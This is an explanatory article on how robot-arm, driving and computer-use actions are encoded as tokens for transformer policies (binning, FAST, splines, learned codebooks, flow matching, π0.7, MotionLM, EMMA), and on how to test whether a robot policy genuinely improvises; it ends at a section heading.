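# Action tokens and robot improvisation: how machine control is encoded for transformers, and what happens in unfamiliar settings

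## Background: how a transformer controls a machine, and what counts as improvising

Transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, can also control a robot arm, a car or a computer if engineers can encode movements or mouse clicks as something the network can predict. Many of these systems learn by copying human demonstrations. It is harder to tell whether they can also find a method that nobody demonstrated, and the answer depends partly on what counts as improvising.

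### Policies, tokens and imitation

A policy is the program that takes in a machine's sensor readings and an instruction and returns the machine's next action. For a kitchen robot, the readings might be a camera image and the angles of the arm's joints, the instruction might be "put carrot on plate", and the action might be to move the gripper two centimetres to the left. Strictly, the policy returns a probability for each possible action, and software picks an action at random according to those probabilities. The machine moves, the camera takes another picture, and the policy runs again. This cycle repeats until the task ends or time runs out. Researchers call the whole sequence an episode.

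A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text (a word, part of a word, a digit) from a fixed vocabulary. Given the sequence so far, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, building text one token at a time. The tokens don't have to stand for words. If some of them stand for steps along a scale of positions, the model can output a movement the same way it outputs a phrase. Tokens used this way are called action tokens. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses the term more broadly for anything a model produces on the way to a movement, including plans in words, program code, trajectories and lines of reasoning.

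The network learns by imitation. People steer a robot through a task many times, and the robot records each camera image together with the action the person chose at that moment. Training then adjusts the network's policy π to make those recorded actions probable, by maximising the sum of log π(aₜ | oₜ) over all recorded pairs of an observation oₜ and an action aₜ. This simplest form of imitation learning is called behavioural cloning. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) used it on about 130,000 kitchen demonstrations, all successful, which 13 robots recorded over 17 months.

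A policy trained only on successful demonstrations can compound its own errors, because each action affects what it sees next. Suppose the gripper stops a centimetre short of the carrot. The next image differs slightly from anything in the demonstrations, so the next prediction is a little worse, and the following image differs even more. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains compounding errors this way. If errors were independent, a policy that erred once in a thousand steps and took 50 steps a second would complete a 30-second task without error only about 22% of the time. In practice, each error makes others more likely. For continuous movements, the errors can grow exponentially, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). One remedy is to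 ask the expert what to do in the states the policy actually reaches. Another is to add noise to the expert's actions while recording, so that the data include recoveries.

An unfamiliar kitchen causes the same trouble before the policy has made any mistake, because the observations are strange from the first image.

### One control cycle

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete cycle for a policy that the company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. The policy, also called π0.7, is a vision-language-action model (VLA), meaning a model pretrained on images and text and then trained further on robot data to output actions.

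The cycle begins with up to four camera images: one from the front, one from each wrist and, on some robots, one from the rear. A network of about four billion parameters processes these images along with a few frames from the preceding seconds, the current joint angles and a text prompt such as "Task: peel vegetables. Subtask: pick up the peeler." A smaller attached network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, produces the movement as continuous numbers instead of tokens. It starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes.

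Its output is an action chunk, which is 50 future actions predicted at once. Most of the company's robots take 50 actions a second (a control frequency of 50 Hz), so a chunk covers one second of movement. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 actions, then switches to a new chunk. The arm keeps following the old chunk while the network computes the next one. The delay between an observation and the action based on it is called latency. During training, the developers simulated latencies of up to 240 milliseconds so that the movement would stay smooth when the robot switched chunks.

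Each action in the chunk is a target for the joints or the gripper. A lower layer of control, which contains no information about objects such as carrots or peelers, turns these targets into motor commands. For a gripper target, a routine called inverse kinematics first computes the joint angles that would put the gripper there. A conventional controller then compares each joint's measured angle with its target and drives the joint harder when the gap is larger, with a correction for how fast the gap is changing.

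Chunks let a large, slow network run a fast robot, and they also improve performance. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) notes that virtually all leading robot policies use chunks, and that chunking policies outperform those that recompute a single action at every step. On 90 simulated household tasks, a policy that chose one action at a time, but from an image several steps old, did as well as one that executed chunks. This result points away from the usual explanation, that chunks help by keeping the movement consistent from one moment to the next. Human demonstrators' actions were easier to predict from a slightly old image (ten steps old was best), and acting on old images weakens the loop through which errors compound. A chunking policy also learns to predict from images of many different ages,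 which makes it act like several policies combined and so more robust.

The drawback is that the robot briefly can't respond to changes around it. If the carrot rolls away just after the camera takes its picture, the arm keeps reaching for the spot where the carrot was until the next chunk arrives.

### From Gato to general-purpose models

The early systems have been superseded, but their designs are still in use. Gato, which Reed, Żołna and colleagues presented in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), was a single network for 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a real arm. It output text, joint torques or button presses depending on context. Stacking coloured blocks was effectively its only real-world task, as Brohan and colleagues pointed out when they introduced RT-1 later that year. RT-1 was small, with 35 million parameters. It handled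 over 700 kitchen instructions and issued commands three times a second. In *RT-2* (2023), Brohan, Brown and colleagues trained vision-language models of up to 55 billion parameters to write robot actions as strings of text tokens, and coined the term "vision-language-action model" for the result. OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, followed in 2024. In the same year, π0, an ancestor of π0.7, joined a vision-language model to an action expert.

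All of these needed robot data. Since September 2026, several groups have instead used general-purpose models to control robots without such data. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra choose every motion target, with no robot-specific training and no learned policy between the model and the arm. This arrangement is direct control. At each turn, the model receives three camera views and the robot's state, and replies with a waypoint, which is a target position and, if needed, an orientation. Ordinary planning software then moves the gripper there. GPT-6 Astra outperformed all 40 policies on a public simulation leaderboard, though it completed fewer than a quarter of its trials. Others soon adopted the idea. *JustRUA* (2026), a controlled November study of the same model, lists about ten other studies and systems built on general-purpose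 models. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) treats continuous control as an established alternative to having the model write a program or hand over to a trained policy.

### Grades of novelty

"The robot did something new" can mean very different things. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) starts with the instruction "put carrot on plate" and sorts possible variations on that task into 22 kinds, according to whether they affect the image, the wording, or the movement a competent policy would have to make.

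| What is new | The carrot task | What the policy must change |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The carrot lies at the far end of the counter. | The path of the arm |
| Object | A courgette takes the carrot's place. | The path and the grip |
| Room | The kitchen appears nowhere in the training data. | Possibly little, but every image looks different |
| Combination of skills | The demonstrations include opening drawers and putting carrots on plates, but never a carrot that starts in a drawer. | The way known skills join up |
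| Robot body | All demonstrations come from a robot with two short arms; this one has a single long arm. | The movements, sometimes the method |
| Method | The carrot is at the bottom of a tall jar, too deep for the gripper, so the robot tips the jar over the plate. | The method itself |

According to Physical Intelligence, most commercial robots stay in factories and warehouses, where the objects and their places are known in advance, because new rooms are difficult for them. Working in an unfamiliar home takes both physical skill and some common sense about where things belong. Compositional generalisation means doing a new task by recombining skills from other tasks. A trial is zero-shot when a policy attempts a task without demonstrations of it or further training for it. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on data for a particular task or robot.

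The taxonomy covers most of the table but leaves out multi-step tasks, and it varies the task more than the method. The closest match for the last row is the benchmark in *RoboWits* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In one task, a robot has to retrieve a cube, which in the harder versions sits deep inside a cup or in a cup stuck to the table. The instructions name only the goal. For example, a robot is told to pinch a bank card, with no hint that sliding the card to the table's edge would make that possible.

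The rows overlap. For example, a change of body can force a change of method. Ai and colleagues saw this when a long-armed robot put a shirt into a bag with one arm, although the demonstrators had needed a second arm to hold the bag open.

### What a trial must show

Researchers who study animals and children have faced a similar problem for decades. Huebner and Fichtel (2015), in *Innovation and behavioral flexibility in wild redfronted lemurs (Eulemur rufifrons)*, use the classic definition of animal innovation as a solution to a new problem or a new solution to an old one. Psychologists usually define creative work as both original and useful, and *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (2025) applies this standard to AI models. For robots, *Advancing Improvisation in Human-Robot Construction Collaboration* (2026) ties improvisation to situations outside the training distribution. Together,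 these definitions give a workable test. A robot's method counts as improvised if it is absent from the relevant training data, serves the goal, fits the circumstances, and recurs too often to be easily explained as an accident.

Copying is much easier than inventing, so a robot's success is weak evidence of invention if its demonstrations or instructions included the method. Carr, Kendal and Flynn (2016), in *Eureka!*, review an experiment in which children had to bend a pipe cleaner into a hook to lift a small bucket out of a tube. Most of the youngest children failed, but nearly all the children succeeded after a demonstration. GPT-6 Astra appeared resourceful when it moved an idle wrist camera to get a better view of a rack, but Zhang and colleagues note that the prompt had recommended using idle cameras that way. Success under step-by-step coaching is weak evidence for the same reason,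 since the method comes from the coach.

To decide whether a behaviour is "absent", it is more useful to compare it with recorded actions for the same task and its near relatives than with all text ever written. The latter standard would be unworkable, since any large model has been trained on text saying that jars can be tipped. Almost every new behaviour also contains old parts, which is why Carr and colleagues consider a strict definition of novelty unwise. For example, when RT-2 was asked for something to use as a hammer, it selected a rock. The selection drew on knowledge from the web, but the movement was an ordinary pick-up from the robot data, and Brohan and colleagues say that the model's physical skills stayed within the range of those data. RT-2 therefore improvised only in its choice of tool.

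Serving the goal is the easy condition to check because a benchmark can measure it. Fit is less obvious, because a policy that tips every jar will eventually tip the right one. To show fit, a policy should lift the carrot normally when it lies on the counter, tip the jar when the carrot is out of reach, and try something else when the jar is glued down. Lin and colleagues deliberately build such contrasts by removing the object that the known solution depends on, or by adding a decoy, such as a soft board that looks like a rigid lever.

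Seeing a method recur helps rule out luck. A policy draws its actions from a probability distribution, so an odd movement will occasionally succeed by chance, and a single video can't show whether that happened. Carr and colleagues make the same complaint about single trials with children, where an accident and a purposeful solution can look identical. Repetition also indicates learning in children, but in a robot whose network stays fixed between trials, it shows only that the policy tends to produce the method in that situation, which is enough for this purpose.

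### Why absence is hard to establish

The most important condition is also the hardest to check. Ai and colleagues admit that with a dataset as large and varied as theirs, they cannot say definitively which tasks are "seen" and which "unseen". A related skill may be in the data under another label, or occur in passing while the robot does something else, and a search by task name would miss both.

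In its announcement of *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence reports that the robot could load a sweet potato into an air fryer when a person talked it through the steps, although nobody had collected demonstrations of that task. After a long search for the source of this ability, the developers found two episodes from a home in which a robot closes an air fryer, and some material in DROID, an open dataset recorded with a different arm. Neither looked much like what the robot did in the trials, and the developers suspect that pretraining on web images and text also contributed. The task as a whole was new even though the training data included the appliance, and nobody can say how much each source contributed. Outsiders cannot do this kind of search at all when a developer keeps its training data private.

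Experimenters can partly avoid this problem by designing the test situation instead of searching the training data. If no one has recorded a particular robot folding laundry, its folding movements cannot be direct copies of recordings from that robot. If a small change to the scene blocks the known solution, replaying that solution will fail. A similar solution could still appear somewhere in the data, but both designs make direct copying a less likely explanation.

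## Turning arm movements into tokens

A policy can produce only the movements that its encoding can express, so the encoding affects improvisation as well as the robot's speed and precision. An arm's action is a short list of continuous numbers: how far the gripper should move along each of three axes, how far it should turn about each, and how wide it should open. A language model, however, outputs tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Engineers have found several ways to convert between the two.

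### Binning

The simplest way to encode a movement is to divide the range of each number describing it into equal intervals, called bins, and use the bin's index as the token. Brohan and colleagues represented each RT-1 action with eleven numbers, each divided into 256 bins. Seven control the arm and gripper, three control the wheeled base, and the last switches between moving the arm, moving the base and ending the episode.

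Suppose the gripper can move up to 5 cm either way along one axis in a single step. Each bin then covers about 0.39 mm of the 10 cm range. A movement of +1.2 cm falls in bin 158, counting from zero. To execute token 158, software looks up the middle of that bin, which is +1.191 cm. The error here is under 0.1 mm, and for any movement within the range, common or unusual, it is at most half a bin, or about 0.2 mm.

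For RT-2, Brohan and colleagues wrote each action as a string of eight integers: a flag for ending the episode, three displacements, three rotations and the gripper opening. An action might read "0 158 128 91 241 5 101 127". One of the two pretrained models already had a token for every integer up to 1,000. The other didn't, so they overwrote its 256 least-used tokens. When the prompt asks for a robot action, software restricts the model's output to valid action tokens.

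Binning produces long token sequences because every dimension needs a token at every step. RT-1 takes three actions a second and needs 33 tokens a second. A two-armed robot that folds T-shirts has 14 dimensions and takes 50 actions a second, so it needs 700. A single arm with seven dimensions at 20 Hz needs 140. *NAT* (Jawaid, Swerdlow and Xiang, 2026) reports that a model of five billion parameters took 12.6 milliseconds a token. At that rate, the 140 tokens for one second of the single arm's movement take about 1.8 seconds to produce.

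Most of these tokens are also nearly redundant. If the bins divide a one-metre range of positions, each is 3.9 mm wide. An arm moving at 10 cm a second covers 2 mm per step at 50 Hz, so its next token is the same as the last about half the time and the neighbouring one otherwise. A network can score well in training just by copying the previous token. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, isolated this effect by training a small transformer to draw a smooth curve through four given points. As they raised the number of samples per curve from 25 to 800, keeping the curves equally complex, the prediction error climbed steeply until the model just repeated the first value. On real robots, their binned policies made no progress at clearing a table at 20 Hz or folding T-shirts at 50 Hz.

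At lower frequencies, binning works nearly as well as compressed encodings. In *TOAST*, Shirai, Motoda and colleagues (2026) trained policies at 10 Hz for LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark. When trained on all the demonstrations, the policy with binning completed 89.5% of trials, against 92.4% for the best compressed encoding.

### FAST: describing the shape of a movement

FAST, short for Frequency-space Action Sequence Tokenization, encodes the shape of a whole action chunk instead of listing its positions. The central step comes from JPEG image compression. Take one dimension of an eight-step chunk, in which the gripper starts slowly, speeds up and slows down again:

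0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.80

FAST normalises these values by rescaling each dimension so that the 1st percentile of the training data maps to −1 and the 99th to 1. Using percentiles prevents a few extreme readings from squeezing the rest into a narrow range.

The discrete cosine transform then rewrites the N values x₀, x₁, … as a sum of N cosine waves. The weight of wave number k is

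C(k) = s(k) · Σₙ xₙ cos(π(2n + 1)k / 2N),

where s(0) = √(1/N) and s(k) = √(2/N) for all the other waves. Low-numbered waves carry the overall shape and high-numbered ones the sharp jumps. For the movement above, the weights are 1.13, −0.84, 0, 0.04, 0, −0.01, 0 and 0.01. Nearly everything is in the first two.

Next, FAST multiplies the weights by 10 and rounds them to whole numbers, which leaves 11, −8 and six zeros. This is the only step that loses information. Reversing the transform gives 0.00, 0.06, 0.17, 0.31, 0.47, 0.61, 0.72 and 0.78, so the largest error is about 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. A multiplier of 100 would give 113, −84, 0, 4, 0, −1, 0 and 1, which is more accurate but harder to compress.

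A real action has several dimensions. FAST orders their rounded weights from lowest to highest frequency, listing every dimension's weight at one frequency before moving to the next. If a second dimension's weights were 3, −2 and six zeros, the combined sequence would be 11, 3, −8, −2 and then twelve zeros. The policy therefore predicts the broad movement before the details, which Pertsch and colleagues found made the robot's behaviour more stable.

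The final step is byte-pair encoding, which language models also use to build their vocabularies. It repeatedly merges neighbouring symbols that often occur together into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches 1,024 tokens. A long run of zeros can become a single token. One second of T-shirt folding shrinks from 700 tokens to 53. Each second of movement takes roughly 30 tokens per arm at most control frequencies, because sampling a smooth movement more often doesn't make its shape more complicated. FAST+ is a ready-made version with a vocabulary fitted to a million action chunks from many kinds of robot.

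The merging is partly arbitrary. If the vocabulary contains both "11, 3" and "3, −8" as single tokens, the same sequence can be split in more than one way, and every split decodes to the same movement. FAST always trains on the same split. TOAST picks one at random from up to 64 likely candidates each time a demonstration comes up in training, which makes the network less likely to memorise the quirks of any one split. Shirai and colleagues found that the random splits added only 0.5 percentage points on LIBERO with all the demonstrations, but 6.8 points with a sixteenth of them.

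### Splines

A spline code also describes a smooth curve with a few numbers, but each number corresponds to a part of the chunk instead of a frequency. The curve is y(u) = Σᵢ cᵢNᵢ(u), where u is the time within the chunk, the Nᵢ are fixed functions that peak at different times, and the cᵢ are adjustable weights called control points. *LAST* (2026) fits each dimension separately, choosing the control points that minimise the squared distance between the curve and the recorded actions. It uses smooth functions for position and rotation, and flat steps for the gripper because a gripper tends to snap open or shut.

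BEAST, an earlier spline tokenizer, sorts each control point into one of 256 bins. With five control points for each of seven dimensions, a chunk takes 35 tokens. Each block of tokens covers a fixed length of time, so a slow reach through empty air uses as many tokens per second as a delicate contact. *SplineWAM* (2026) identifies this as the weakness. In its tests, BEAST scored 0.3 points higher than plain action chunking on one simulated benchmark and 4.1 points lower on another. Splines of adjustable duration did better, but they too fell below plain chunking when the fit was too loose, because the curve lost the detail needed for contact.

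### Learned codebooks

FAST and splines rely on predefined curves. A learned tokenizer instead uses a neural network that learns how to summarise movements. An encoder compresses the chunk into one or more vectors. In a step called vector quantisation, a quantiser replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a list called a codebook, and the entry's index becomes the token. A decoder turns the entries back into actions. Engineers train the three parts to reproduce recorded movements, freeze them, and then train the policy to predict the indices.

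For example, if the encoder outputs (0.9, 0.2), the nearest entry might be number 7, at (1.0, 0.0), which leaves a remainder of (−0.1, 0.2). Residual vector quantisation looks up this remainder in a second codebook, where the nearest entry might be number 3, at (−0.1, 0.1). The tokens "7, 3" then stand for (0.9, 0.1). Each further level refines the result and multiplies the number of possible combinations, so eight tokens from codebooks of 128 entries can distinguish 2⁵⁶ movements. *M²Tok* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar multiplication by splitting the vector into segments, each with its own codebook.

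Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) use residual quantisation in *ActionPiece* to turn eight steps of movement into 16 tokens. They worry that compression can erase the small adjustments that fit a movement to its circumstances. For example, two demonstrations might reach for cups 4 mm apart. If the tokenizer shifts the endpoint for the left cup 3 mm to the right and the endpoint for the right cup 3 mm to the left, both errors are small, but the reach for the left cup now ends further right than the other. No policy can correct this, because even perfectly predicted tokens decode to the wrong movement. ActionPiece therefore trains the tokenizer with an added penalty that pushes physically similar chunks of movement closer together in the code than dissimilar ones.

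Researchers disagree about how much accurate reconstruction matters. Xu and colleagues conclude that more accurate reconstruction leads directly to higher success. *Beyond Reconstruction* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 learned tokenizers and found that a policy needs reasonably accurate reconstruction, but further accuracy beyond that point does not predict success. Jawaid and colleagues' results fit this second view. FAST reproduced LIBERO's movements more accurately than their own tokenizer, NAT, but policies using FAST succeeded less often.

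Chen and colleagues trace the gap to the policy's mistakes. A policy regularly produces token sequences that no demonstration contains, and standard training doesn't limit how far the decoded movement can then stray. Under binning, a token that is off by one moves the gripper a fraction of a millimetre, but neighbouring entries in a learned codebook, such as 7 and 8, may represent unrelated movements. To address this, they corrupt some tokens while training the tokenizer and require the decoder to recover the original movement.

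Tokenizers may also decode unfamiliar movements badly, which matters for improvisation, because a learned codebook is most accurate on movements like those in its training data. The severity depends on the design. Jawaid and colleagues trained several tokenizers only on human hand motion and then used them for a robot arm. Compared with versions trained on all kinds of data, three earlier designs lost 18 to 33 points of success on LIBERO's long tasks, while NAT lost 3.5. NAT's quantiser has no learned codebook and rounds each number in the vector to one of a few fixed levels.

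### Drift and waiting

Many robots' actions are increments, such as "move 3 mm further left", so small errors can add up. In *ActionCodec2*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) encoded LIBERO demonstrations with several tokenizers, then decoded and replayed them without camera feedback. FAST reproduced each action to within 1 mm, but the arm drifted about 40 mm over an episode, and a tenth of the replays failed. This test is a worst case, because a working policy receives new images and can correct some of the drift.

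ActionCodec2 limits drift by carrying each step's rounding error into the next step. Suppose the available moves are multiples of 10 mm and the arm should advance 3.4 mm three times. Rounding each step separately gives 0, 0 and 0, which leaves the arm 10.2 mm behind. ActionCodec2 also rounds the first step to 0, but it adds the missing 3.4 mm to the second step. That step becomes 6.8 mm, which rounds to 10 and overshoots by 3.2 mm. Subtracting the overshoot from the third step leaves 0.2 mm, which rounds to 0. The arm finishes 0.2 mm short of its target and is never more than 5 mm off.

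Dong and colleagues also prove that the minimum number of moves such a scheme needs for each axis is 1 + R/2ε, rounded up, where R is the range over which one step can vary and ε is the tolerance either way. An arm that moves at up to 1.2 metres a second under 15 Hz control can travel 80 mm in either direction per step, so R is 160 mm. With a tolerance of 5 mm, 17 moves per axis are enough. Binning absolute positions across a four-metre workspace would take 400 bins for the same tolerance. The tokenizer then merges moves that often occur together, producing an average of 8.8 tokens a second. Because the fixed set of moves covers everything the arm can do, the error limit also holds for unfamiliar movements.

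Some tokenizers also delay the robot's first action. FAST can't decode any action until the policy has produced every token in the chunk. ActionCodec2 releases each action as soon as its own tokens are complete. NAT releases actions in groups. It encodes 32 steps in 14 tokens, ordered by time, and the first four tokens decode to the first eight actions. At 30 Hz those actions last 267 milliseconds, during which the policy can produce the remaining tokens.

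### Waypoints written as text

Pretraining on web text doesn't teach a general-purpose model to associate token 158 with a movement, but the model can write numbers. *Keypoint Action Tokens Enable In-Context Imitation Learning in Robotics* (2024) describes the gripper by three imaginary points fixed to it, whose nine coordinates the model writes as ordinary characters. Three points are enough to determine the gripper's position and orientation. The model predicts the coordinates separately, so the points may not form a triangle with the correct dimensions. Software then finds the closest valid triangle and computes the pose from it.

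A waypoint can also be a tool call, in which the model fills in the fields of a function defined by engineers, such as move_to(x=0.420, y=−0.100, z=0.150). The fixed format lets software check the values before the arm moves. Three decimals of a metre give millimetre steps, so the notation is unlikely to limit precision. Locating the carrot from camera images is harder. Plain numbers also work for models trained on robot data. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) lists VLA-0, a VLA that writes its actions as text without any change to the underlying vision-language model.

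Lower-level software does much of the work of turning a waypoint into movement. An inverse-kinematics solver looks for joint angles that reach the target, and it may find several solutions or none. For example, an arm that moves in a flat plane and has two 30 cm links can reach a target 30 cm to the right of its base and 30 cm up in two ways. The first link can point right and the second up, or the first up and the second right. The arm can't reach a target 70 cm away. Once the solver has found a reachable pose, a motion planner picks a route to it from the current pose that respects the joints' limits and avoids the obstacles it has been given.

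This division of labour lets a model with no robot training control an arm, but it also limits the methods available. Tipping a jar over a plate is easy to write as a few poses, but smoothing a wrinkled shirt depends on speed and pressure between the poses, which a list of waypoints leaves out. Pertsch and colleagues similarly object that such schemes can work with few or no robot examples, but their reliance on hand-designed controllers limits their generality.

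### Flow matching

In many current VLAs, tokens don't produce the executed movement. According to Kadam and Parsa, the default in frontier systems is an action expert that uses flow matching, a way of training a network to turn random numbers, step by step, into realistic data.

Training blends a demonstrated chunk a with an equally long list of random numbers ω to get x = τa + (1 − τ)ω, where τ is a random fraction between 0 and 1. The network receives x, τ and the observation, and learns to predict a − ω, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. The loss is the squared error of that prediction. For example, if a demonstrated value is 0.4, the random number is −0.6 and τ is 0.25, the blended value is −0.35 and the network should predict 1.0.

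At run time, with no demonstration, the network starts from fresh random numbers, predicts a direction, moves the numbers a fraction of the way and predicts again. In the example, five steps of 0.2 would take −0.6 through −0.4, −0.2, 0 and 0.2 to 0.4. All the numbers in the chunk change together, so 50 actions need no more steps than a single action.

Predicting the action directly is simpler, but a network trained that way averages over its demonstrations. If half the demonstrators went round a vase on the left and half on the right, the average path goes through the vase. Flow matching avoids this because some random starting points lead left and others lead right. Action tokens avoid it too, because a model can give both routes a high probability and then pick one.

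### Tokens for training, flow for movement

An action expert starts with random weights, so training it together with a pretrained model can disrupt what the main network (the backbone) learned from the web. During training, each error produces a gradient, which determines how every weight changes, and the gradients from an untrained expert are poor at first. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues had trained π0 this way. In their 2025 paper, *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, the model grasps a piece of trash when instructed to put a spoon in a bin. Freezing the backbone protects its knowledge, but the frozen model scored zero at putting items in a drawer, because web pretraining alone doesn't produce the features that movement requires.

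Their solution, knowledge insulation, trains the two parts on the same demonstrations in different formats. The backbone learns to predict each movement as FAST tokens, with the same next-token objective as in its pretraining. The expert learns the continuous version by flow matching. It takes the backbone's internal activations as input, but its gradients are blocked from flowing back into the backbone. This works only because predicting the tokens already forces the backbone to represent the movement. A mask also prevents the model from using either the tokens or the continuous actions to predict the other.

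At run time the robot skips the tokens and executes the expert's output. Training on both formats takes about 20% more computation per step but far fewer steps. On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many steps to reach similar performance. Binned tokens also helped as a training target, though less than FAST. According to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026), Physical Intelligence first trained π0.5 on tokens alone and added the expert in a second stage, then merged the two stages in π0.6.

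### The architecture of π0.7

π0.7 follows the same recipe, with a backbone that comes from Gemma 3, an open vision-language model. Ai and colleagues changed mainly what goes into the model. Each camera supplies up to six frames taken a second apart, which the vision encoder compresses to the size of a single frame. The prompt can include up to three subgoal images, which show how the scene should look a few seconds later. A separate image generator with 14 billion parameters draws new ones whenever the subtask changes, or after four seconds.

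The prompt also describes how well to do the task. In training, each episode has labels for its length, its quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. This let the developers include clumsy and failed attempts without teaching the robot to imitate them. At run time, they ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. Another label sets whether the policy outputs joint angles or gripper poses. The developers randomly leave out parts of the prompt during training, so the policy also works when some are missing.

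Ai and colleagues say that the expert processes 50 "action tokens", one for each step in the chunk. These are continuous vectors, but in transformer jargon any item in the network's input sequence is a token. Each of the 50 can draw on all the others and on the backbone's activations. π0.7 uses action tokens in the stricter sense, as symbols from a fixed list, only as FAST targets for training the backbone.

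Speed was one of the main reasons for adding a flow-matching expert. In January 2025, Pertsch and colleagues reported that generating a one-second chunk of actions took about 750 milliseconds with FAST tokens, against 100 with flow matching. That argument is weaker now, because Jawaid and colleagues, using a 450-million-parameter model, got the first actions from NAT tokens in 19 milliseconds and a full chunk from a flow-matching expert in 42. The expert still succeeded more often on average.

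The table compares the encodings for a single seven-dimensional arm, except in the last row, where the length is π0.7's. Jawaid and colleagues measured the three delays given in milliseconds on two 450-million-parameter models, one trained with NAT tokens and the other with FAST+ tokens.

| Encoding | Length of one second of movement | Precision | Speed | Tokens decoded at run time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
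| Binning | 140 tokens at 20 Hz | Within half a bin, for any movement in range | Slow, with one prediction per dimension per step | Yes |
| FAST+ | About 24 tokens at 20 Hz | Set by the rounding; errors can add up | 98 ms to the first action | Yes |
| Splines (BEAST) | 35 tokens | Good for smooth movement, weaker at contact | No action until the curve is complete | Yes |
| Learned tokenizer (NAT) | About 9 tokens at 20 Hz | Depends on the design and training data | 19 ms to the first actions | Yes |
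| Error-correcting moves (ActionCodec2) | About 9 tokens at 15 Hz | Within a chosen tolerance, such as 5 mm | Each action available as soon as its tokens are | Yes |
| Text waypoints | One pose per movement, however long it lasts | As many decimals as the model writes | One model reply per waypoint or batch of waypoints | Yes, as ordinary text |
| FAST tokens plus a flow-matching expert | 50 continuous vectors at 50 Hz | No rounding to a vocabulary | About 47 ms for a full chunk | No, only used in training |

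## Turning driving and computer use into tokens

A car's motion is simpler to encode than an arm's. A car moves on a nearly flat surface and has two main controls, speed and steering, so a plan for the next few seconds is a curve seen from above. A computer agent's action is simpler still, usually a point on the screen or some text to type. Driving and computer use both rely on the methods already described for arms (binning, numbers written as text, flow matching), but a wrong token has different consequences.

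### Driving in half-second steps

*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023), from the robotaxi company Waymo, forecasts traffic the way a language model continues a sentence. It predicts where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will go over the next eight seconds. Each road user gets 16 tokens, one every half second, and each token stands for a step forwards and sideways.

A half-second step can cover up to 18 metres in either direction along each axis, which allows for speeds of about 80 mph. Dividing that range into 128 bins makes each bin 0.28 m wide, but having a token for every pair of forward and sideways values would require a vocabulary of 16,384. Because velocity changes little between steps, each token records only how the step differs from the previous one. Thirteen possible changes per axis are enough, which gives a vocabulary of 13 × 13 = 169 tokens.

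A car travelling at a steady 73 km/h moves 3.6 m into the left lane over four seconds. It advances 10.125 m per step, exactly 36 bins, so only its sideways movement changes from step to step. In the table, changes are assumed to run from −6 to +6 bins, and the 169 combinations are numbered in order, so token 84 means "repeat the last step".

| Time (s) | Forward (m) | Left (m) | Left, in whole bins | Bins moved in this step | Change from last step | Token |
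|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 84 |
| 1.0 | 20.3 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | +2 | 86 |
| 1.5 | 30.4 | 1.1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 84 |
| 2.0 | 40.5 | 1.8 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 84 |
| 2.5 | 50.6 | 2.5 | 9 | 3 | +1 | 85 |
| 3.0 | 60.8 | 3.1 | 11 | 2 | −1 | 83 |
| 3.5 | 70.9 | 3.5 | 12 | 1 | −1 | 83 |
| 4.0 | 81.0 | 3.6 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 84 |

The whole manoeuvre takes eight tokens, and the decoded path ends 6 cm too far to the left. Rounding errors don't build up, because the encoder picks each step to land as close as possible to the next true position.

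A wrong token is more serious. If the second token were 87 instead of 86, the car would move one extra bin to the left in that step and, if the other tokens stayed the same, in each of the next six. It would finish almost 2 m off, more than half a lane. The model can compensate in later tokens, since each one depends on those before it.

Forecasting road users together matters as much as the encoding. At each half-second step, the model picks a token for every road user at once, based on everyone's earlier tokens. Seff and colleagues justify the simultaneous choice by noting that drivers generally need at least 500 milliseconds to lift off the accelerator when a car ahead brakes. In one recorded scene, separate forecasts showed a car being hit from behind as it changed lanes, while the joint forecast showed the car in the next lane slowing to let it in.

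Each pass through the model produces one possible future, so the developers generate many and group similar ones to estimate how likely each outcome is. For two road users, generating 16 futures took about 20 milliseconds, and generating 256 took 138 milliseconds. *SMART* (2024), a later next-token model of traffic, describes related work that builds on MotionLM to simulate many vehicles at once.

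### Positions written as text

A year later, another Waymo group dropped the special vocabulary. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Google's Gemini model to plan a car's own path. The model receives video from cameras around the car, a command from the navigation system such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions. It outputs future positions as ordinary decimal numbers, which other software converts into acceleration and steering. To two decimal places, the lane change above would begin "10.13, 0.10", then "20.25, 0.50".

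Each of these positions takes about ten tokens if every digit and punctuation mark is its own token, compared with one in MotionLM. Hwang and colleagues accepted the longer output because text let them use one format for every task, including detecting objects and tracing lanes, and reuse as much as possible of what Gemini learned in pretraining. Training the planner requires no human labels because the recording of a drive already contains the car's later positions.

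When a model writes positions as text, the size of an error depends on which digit is wrong. Changing "20.25" to "20.26" moves the point by a centimetre, and changing it to "30.25" moves it by ten metres. The second mistake is easier to catch, because no car could follow the resulting path.

### A reason, then a trajectory

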